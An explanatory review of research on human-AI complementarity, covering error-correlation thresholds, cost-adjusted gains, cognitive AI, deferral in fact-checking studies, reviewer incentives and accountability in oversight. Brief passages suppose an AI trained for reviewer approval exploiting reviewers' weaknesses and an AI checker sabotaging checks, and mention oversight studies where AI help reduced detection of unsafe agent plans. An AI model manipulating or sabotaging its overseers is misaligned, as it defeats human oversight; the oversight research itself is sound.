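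*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* examines what knowledge is enough for a person to benefit from an AI's estimates. The person knows how good their own estimates are and how those estimates relate to the AI's, but not how closely the AI's estimates track the truth. They want a rule that is at least as good as ignoring the AI in every scenario they consider possible, and better in at least one. With normally distributed errors, such a rule exists if the AI's estimates have at least a minimum positive relationship with the truth and its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the person's.

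If the errors may be positively correlated, the condition becomes

$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{variance of the human's noise}}{\text{variance of the human's estimates}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the largest covariance between the two parties' errors that the person considers possible, and $\delta$ is the smallest covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth. If noise makes up 30% of the variance in the human's estimates and $\delta$ is 0.5, for example, $\gamma$ must be below 0.15. The better the human, the harder this is to satisfy. A person who knew exactly how good the AI was could benefit from any new information it provided, so the difficulty comes from the uncertainty.

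This guarantees only that the person will do better than they would alone, which is weaker than complementarity. Even so, current language models may not meet the condition. The researchers found that the models' errors were positively correlated with people's in forecasting and social-science data. Asking a model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

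*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) goes further and proposes a threshold. Its theorem states that, for yes-or-no decisions, a rule combining the human's and the AI's answers and confidence can beat the better of the two only if the correlation between their errors is below a certain value. The theorem assumes that confidence comes from normally distributed signals, and it doesn't cover discussion, in which people and AI might arrive at an answer that neither had before. In a test on 4,000 human–AI pairs classifying images, pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average, while those above it gained 0.3%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

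The threshold itself is flawed. For two parties with the same accuracy $a$, the formula gives $a^2/(1-a)$, which is 3.2 at 80% accuracy. No correlation can exceed 1, so a threshold of 3.2 rules nothing out. The paper's text gives 0.8 instead, using an approximation meant for parties that are only slightly more accurate than chance.

A deeper problem is that, if the two signals are jointly normal and the parties are equally accurate, following the more confident party always helps unless the signals are identical. The gain only shrinks as their errors overlap more. Two parties who are each right 80% of the time would reach 88% together if the noise in their signals were independent, 83% if its correlation were 0.5, and 81% if it were 0.9. This also fits the image data, since a gain of half a percentage point would be hard to distinguish from zero. Guo and colleagues are right that error correlation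 matters a great deal, but a hospital shouldn't use their formula to decide whether a team is worth building.

### Is beating both parties the right test?

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that complementarity is too weak a standard even when a team achieves it. A bad doctor and a bad model can meet it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. The gain may be tiny or not worth the staff time it takes, and average results can improve while some group of patients does worse. Nobody can confirm complementarity until the outcomes are known, and by then an update may have changed the model. Existing theory also explains little about how people and AI reconcile their judgments.

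A team can also do excellent work without outperforming its better member. If an AI makes no mistakes, no team can beat it, but a person who always accepts its answers will be right every time.

Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside things like proper validation, staff training and monitoring. They would also subtract the cost of working together from the gain:

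$$\text{net gain} = \text{reduction in error} - \lambda \times \text{cost}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the reduction in error that an institution demands for each unit of cost. In one of their examples, a forensic examiner and a voice-comparison tool nearly always agree. Combining them adds a little accuracy, but every extra round takes the examiner's time and delays trials, so the laboratory may reasonably decide not to aim for complementarity.

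Rastogi and colleagues could answer some of this from their own text. A hospital could include fairness or staff time in their measure of performance, $F$, as the deferral methods in the 2022 preprint include a cost for human decisions. The taxonomy also covers whether a model predicts the right outcome, such as healthcare need rather than healthcare costs. Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge that the definition allows other objectives but say this doesn't affect their core argument. But this flexibility weakens the complaint about accuracy, which applies better to the experiments than to the 2023 definition.

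The objection about timing is harder to answer. Naming the expected source of complementarity in advance, as Rastogi and colleagues ask, at least gives a reason to expect a gain. But a doctor cannot learn from any choice of $F$ whether to trust the model on the next patient, or whether last year's gain will persist after this year's update.

### How later papers use the taxonomy

Later papers have borrowed the taxonomy's concepts more than they have tested its predictions. Hemmer and colleagues cite it when discussing how people's mental models and experience differ from those of machines. They also point out that it doesn't distinguish the gain a team could make from the gain it actually makes.

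In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario (2026) discusses the weighting model and then studies weighted averages in teams with several people and AI systems, where the order in which they combine their judgments can matter. The paper replaces the usual benchmark with a stricter one, the better judgment on each case. Deferral can at best match this benchmark, by picking the better judgment every time, but blending can beat it when the task is to predict a number, as averaging did in one of the hospital examples.

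None of these papers tests the twelve differences as a set. Hemmer and colleagues come closest, but their picture experiment made the human and the AI err differently without isolating which difference in processing was the cause. A fuller test would change one difference at a time while keeping the human's and the AI's accuracy the same, so that any change in the team's performance could be traced to that difference.

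## What does this work imply for human oversight of AI?

The 2023 paper doesn't directly discuss human oversight, meaning how people check, correct, override or stop an AI system. Its reasoning suggests, though Rastogi and colleagues don't claim this, that a reviewer can improve a machine's decisions only by bringing something the machine lacks, such as different information, aims or available actions, or a tendency to make different errors.

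Suppose a model recommends whether to investigate each of 100 reports of child maltreatment, and is right about 80 of them. A screener who reads only the file the model used might overrule it ten times and be right in five, which leaves the total at 80. Suppose the screener can also call a school or a doctor, and that a call leads to the right answer eight times in ten. If the screener has some idea of where the model goes wrong, and makes ten calls about reports with thin files, where the model is right only half the time, the total rises to 83. If the screener has no such idea and picks ten reports at random, the model is already right about roughly eight of them, so the calls gain nothing.

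Reviewers can also misjudge what they add to an AI's prediction. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes research by Alex Moehring of Purdue University and collaborators on hundreds of radiologists. Those with an AI tool did about as well on average as those without it, even though the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight and also treated it as separate evidence, although they and the AI were often looking at the same information. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI, trained on information the radiologist doesn't have, could sometimes help more.

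### AI that models the people it works with

The weighting model in the 2023 paper treats each case separately, but in a flood or an epidemic each decision changes the situation for the next one. In a 2025 article in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, Gonzalez and Heidari argue that complementarity in such changing situations requires "cognitive AI", meaning systems that emulate how people think.

Cai, Gonzalez and colleagues write in *Cognitive AI* that an ordinary advisory system leaves people to interpret its recommendations and keep track of its limits. A cognitive model adds a running estimate of the person's state of mind, so the system can adjust its advice and how it presents the options. Eventually the AI would work as a teammate with about as much autonomy as the person. One common technique, instance-based learning, predicts choices from past experiences and allows for fading memory.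 Gonzalez told Bittel (2026), in *The Next Generation of AI Won't Replace Humans*, that such a model may start near chance but in some controlled tasks matches up to 95% of a person's choices after a few dozen decisions.

A preprint, *Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation*, objects that AI trained on records of human behaviour already shows human-like patterns, so the distinction between cognitive and data-driven AI matters little in practice. It also argues that if human thinking is noisy and biased, AI should compensate for those faults rather than reproduce them. It proposes judging a design by how well the team performs, whatever theory of the mind the design follows.

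The objection about reproducing faults applies to some uses of cognitive AI but not others. A system can model forgetting to predict when a nurse will need a reminder about an earlier test result, without reproducing that fault itself. But if the AI makes its own decisions through a human-like process, its errors are likely to resemble the person's, so combining their decisions helps less. In oversight, developers who can predict which errors a reviewer will miss can add checks for them, but training that rewards an AI for winning the reviewer's approval could lead it to exploit the same weaknesses.

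Gonzalez and Heidari don't seem to have published a direct reply. In a later article, *Toward Complementary Intelligence* (2026), Gonzalez and Tailia Malloy of the University of Luxembourg still distinguish cognitive AI from AI driven by large amounts of data, but they propose four ways of combining them, which makes choosing between them less important. Neither this proposal nor predicting 95% of someone's choices settles whether teams decide better as a result. Cai and colleagues mention more relevant evidence from simulated rescue missions, in which human–AI pairs coordinated better when the AI could infer its partner's preferences.

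### Recommendations for keeping people in charge

In their 2026 framework, Gonzalez, Heidari and six colleagues recommend that people keep the authority to decide at critical points, while AI analyses the data and monitors how the decision is carried out. In their loan example, AI scores the risk of each application, and human officers decide the borderline cases and communicate the decisions. They also recommend that teams set confidence thresholds for passing cases to a person and require agreement before critical actions.

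Requiring a person and an AI to agree before acting reduces unnecessary actions but increases missed cases. Suppose each calls for action in 90% of the cases that need it and 10% of those that don't, and their errors are independent. Compared with relying on either alone, requiring agreement lowers the rate of unnecessary action from 10% to 1% but raises the share of missed cases from 10% to 19%.

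| Rule | Action taken when needed | Action taken when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| One party decides | 90% | 10% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 1% |
| Either is enough | 99% | 19% |

Requiring agreement therefore suits actions that do more harm when wrongly taken than when wrongly omitted. Cancer screening is usually the opposite. Aarti Singh, one of the eight authors, told Bittel that missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm, and that AI might therefore flag cases the radiologist may have missed. The figures in the table also depend on the person and the AI making errors independently. If they always made the same errors, all three rules would give 90% and 10%. A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation before forming a view is less likely to judge independently of it.

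Gonzalez and colleagues want people to question AI outputs, with interfaces that show how uncertain the AI is and the reasons for its answer. The studies they cite support this advice less than they appear to. They write that clinical teams outperform both clinicians and AI when clinicians learn to question the AI and the system supplies evidence, but the study they cite for this is an experiment on a different subject, how patients evaluate medical consultations. They also cite the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's explanations or confidence.

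Finally, they recommend evaluating how a team works as well as how accurate it is, including how it divides the work, whether the workload is balanced and how often it recovers from errors. Reviews after the event would then lead to changes in both the AI and the human procedures. The authors acknowledge that much of the evidence for complementarity comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes, and may not carry over to long-term or high-stakes use.

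### Checking facts in AI answers

Checking an AI's answer is a predictive decision, because the reviewer estimates whether the answer is right. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested such checking on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence and rated each sentence up to 50 times. The researchers took its most common rating as its answer and the share of ratings that agreed as its confidence. The AI rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Online workers gave five or six ratings per sentence, and their majority vote was correct for 80.6%.

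The researchers then used deferral, giving the human majority the final say wherever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, and overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. Gonzalez and colleagues recommend this kind of confidence threshold, and here it produced complementarity even though the AI was better overall. But the researchers didn't use separate data to choose the threshold, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. Most of the AI's errors would also have gone unchecked by people. By the study's figures, the AI was wrong about 236 sentences, and its confidence was above 62% on about 125 of them.

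The study also compared nine ways of helping reviewers with the uncertain sentences. Only one clearly raised individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed the AI's search results and quoted evidence but not its conclusion. When the display also included the AI's reasoning and judgments, reviewers did better where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong. This complicates the advice to show people an AI's reasons and confidence. Giving reviewers the evidence and letting them draw their own conclusions seems a better way to encourage active questioning.

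When reviewers saw this evidence and decided by majority vote, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from practice, because they let earlier participants join that round. In a later round, individuals without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. The evidence no longer helped people, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, judgments and confidence made them less accurate. Deferral still outperformed both the people and the AI, at 90.3%.

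### Harder tasks and fewer corrections

Deferral barely improved accuracy when a group led by Jain tested it on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions on knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini answered them. On the 952 questions used for the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best deferral rule reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

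Part of the reason is that people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice between their answers would have been right only about 78% of the time. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks, it separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, and a confidence threshold can't bring in a person when the AI is confidently wrong. Yet these tasks included some where people had the most to offer. In one set of conversations, people were slightly more accurate than the AI and tended to catch social manipulation, while the AI tended to catch technical threats.

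Helping the reviewers had mixed results. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two likeliest answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. They improved mainly by adopting its correct suggestions, and did not clearly improve where it was wrong. In another setup, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed those it was uncertain about to people. This helped with some long documents and factual questions but failed on questions about deception. For example, the AI might split a conversation about gardening into questions about the gardening advice, without including one about whether the other AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

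Xu and colleagues tested only one AI model. They also had online workers answer some questions that required expert knowledge, as in the studies that Rastogi and colleagues criticised, so the results give little evidence of how specialists would do.

Their larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a more worrying result. The overall accuracy of three-person committees hardly changed with AI help. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% when they saw three candidate answers and 64.5% when they worked through smaller questions. But on questions the AI got wrong, their accuracy was about 36% without help and between 21% and 22% with it. Reviewers without help also correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans written for AI agents, while the two groups with help correctly judged 81.2% and 84.9%. These comparisons don't establish that the help caused the declines,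 but they support evaluating process as well as accuracy. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed that its reviewers were catching fewer of the AI's errors.

The same study gives a reason to use a human checker and not just a second AI. People's errors were less correlated with an AI model's errors (0.41) than the two AI models' errors were with each other (0.60). But across 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human–AI pairings, even the best deferral rule for each, chosen after seeing the test results, averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human and the AI.

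### The cost of careful inspection

Even a reviewer who could catch the AI's errors may have little reason to look for them. Gérard Cachon and Hamsa Bastani of the Wharton School argue that motivating people to inspect AI output carefully costs more as AI improves. In a discussion reported by Wharton, Cachon said this cost "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

A simplified calculation shows why. Say a careful check costs the reviewer effort worth $c$ and always finds an error if there is one. The AI is wrong with probability $p$, and the employer pays a bonus $w$ whenever the final decision is right. A reviewer who checks gets $w-c$. One who approves everything gets $(1-p)w$ on average. Checking pays only if

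$$w \geq \frac{c}{p}.$$

If the effort of a check is worth $1, the bonus must be at least $10 when the AI is wrong one time in ten, and $100 when it's wrong one time in a hundred. The employer has to pay the bonus on every case, because every checked decision is right. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may therefore rationally prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, or use the AI without a human and accept occasional failures.

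The result depends on what the employer can observe. An employer who could verify each caught error could pay the $100 only for those, averaging $1 per case, if reviewers would accept rare, large payments. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes an audit-based payment scheme that guarantees some human effort at a finite cost, however accurate the AI becomes. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), researchers directed bonuses at cases where they expected human judgment to add the most. The teams performed better, but the bonuses increased mental load and people completed fewer tasks.

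Sending people only the doubtful cases also makes checking more worthwhile. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the AI was wrong about 12.3% of all sentences but 39.5% of those below the threshold. By the formula above, that would cut the bonus needed for a $1 check from about $8 to about $2.50. But the saving comes from skipping the other sentences, which contained more than half of the AI's errors. Cachon and Bastani's related suggestion, to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, has the same limit, because it doesn't help reviewers find failures that nobody predicted.

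### Keeping a person who adds no accuracy

A person may be needed to answer for a decision as well as to improve it. Gonzalez and colleagues write that AI can enforce rules and keep detailed logs but can't bear responsibility for harm, so people should sign off on consequential decisions. This reason can apply even when the person doesn't make the decisions more accurate. Suppose a bank's model predicts defaults better than any of its loan officers, and one officer always follows it. A refused applicant can still demand an explanation from the officer, who has a duty to give one, and the regulator knows whom to question.

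Jain and colleagues put more weight on performance. They call complementarity a requirement for effective human oversight, and write that if AI alone consistently outperforms human–AI teams, "there is little rationale for retaining humans in most decision-making loops". That is too strong if someone still has to answer for the decision. They also give reasons to keep humans involved that average accuracy wouldn't capture. People's values change, so an AI can't work out what they want in entirely new situations without consulting them. And an AI checker might one day be able to sabotage the checks. Guarding against sabotage is still a way to get better decisions, but a test on ordinary cases could show no benefit.

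Accountability and accuracy can conflict. If the loan officer is allowed to overrule the model, the decisions may get worse, as they did in several of the clinical studies when doctors rejected an AI's advice. If the officer has no real power to overrule it, or only a few seconds per application, the officer takes the blame for decisions someone else controls. A bank could avoid some of this by holding responsible the people who chose the model, set its thresholds and can suspend it. Those people wouldn't need to predict defaults better than the model, but they would need good evidence of how reliably the whole arrangement works. A record of past complementarity could be part of that evidence, as Ferrario and colleagues argue. The refused applicant would still need someone with the time and authority to hear an appeal.
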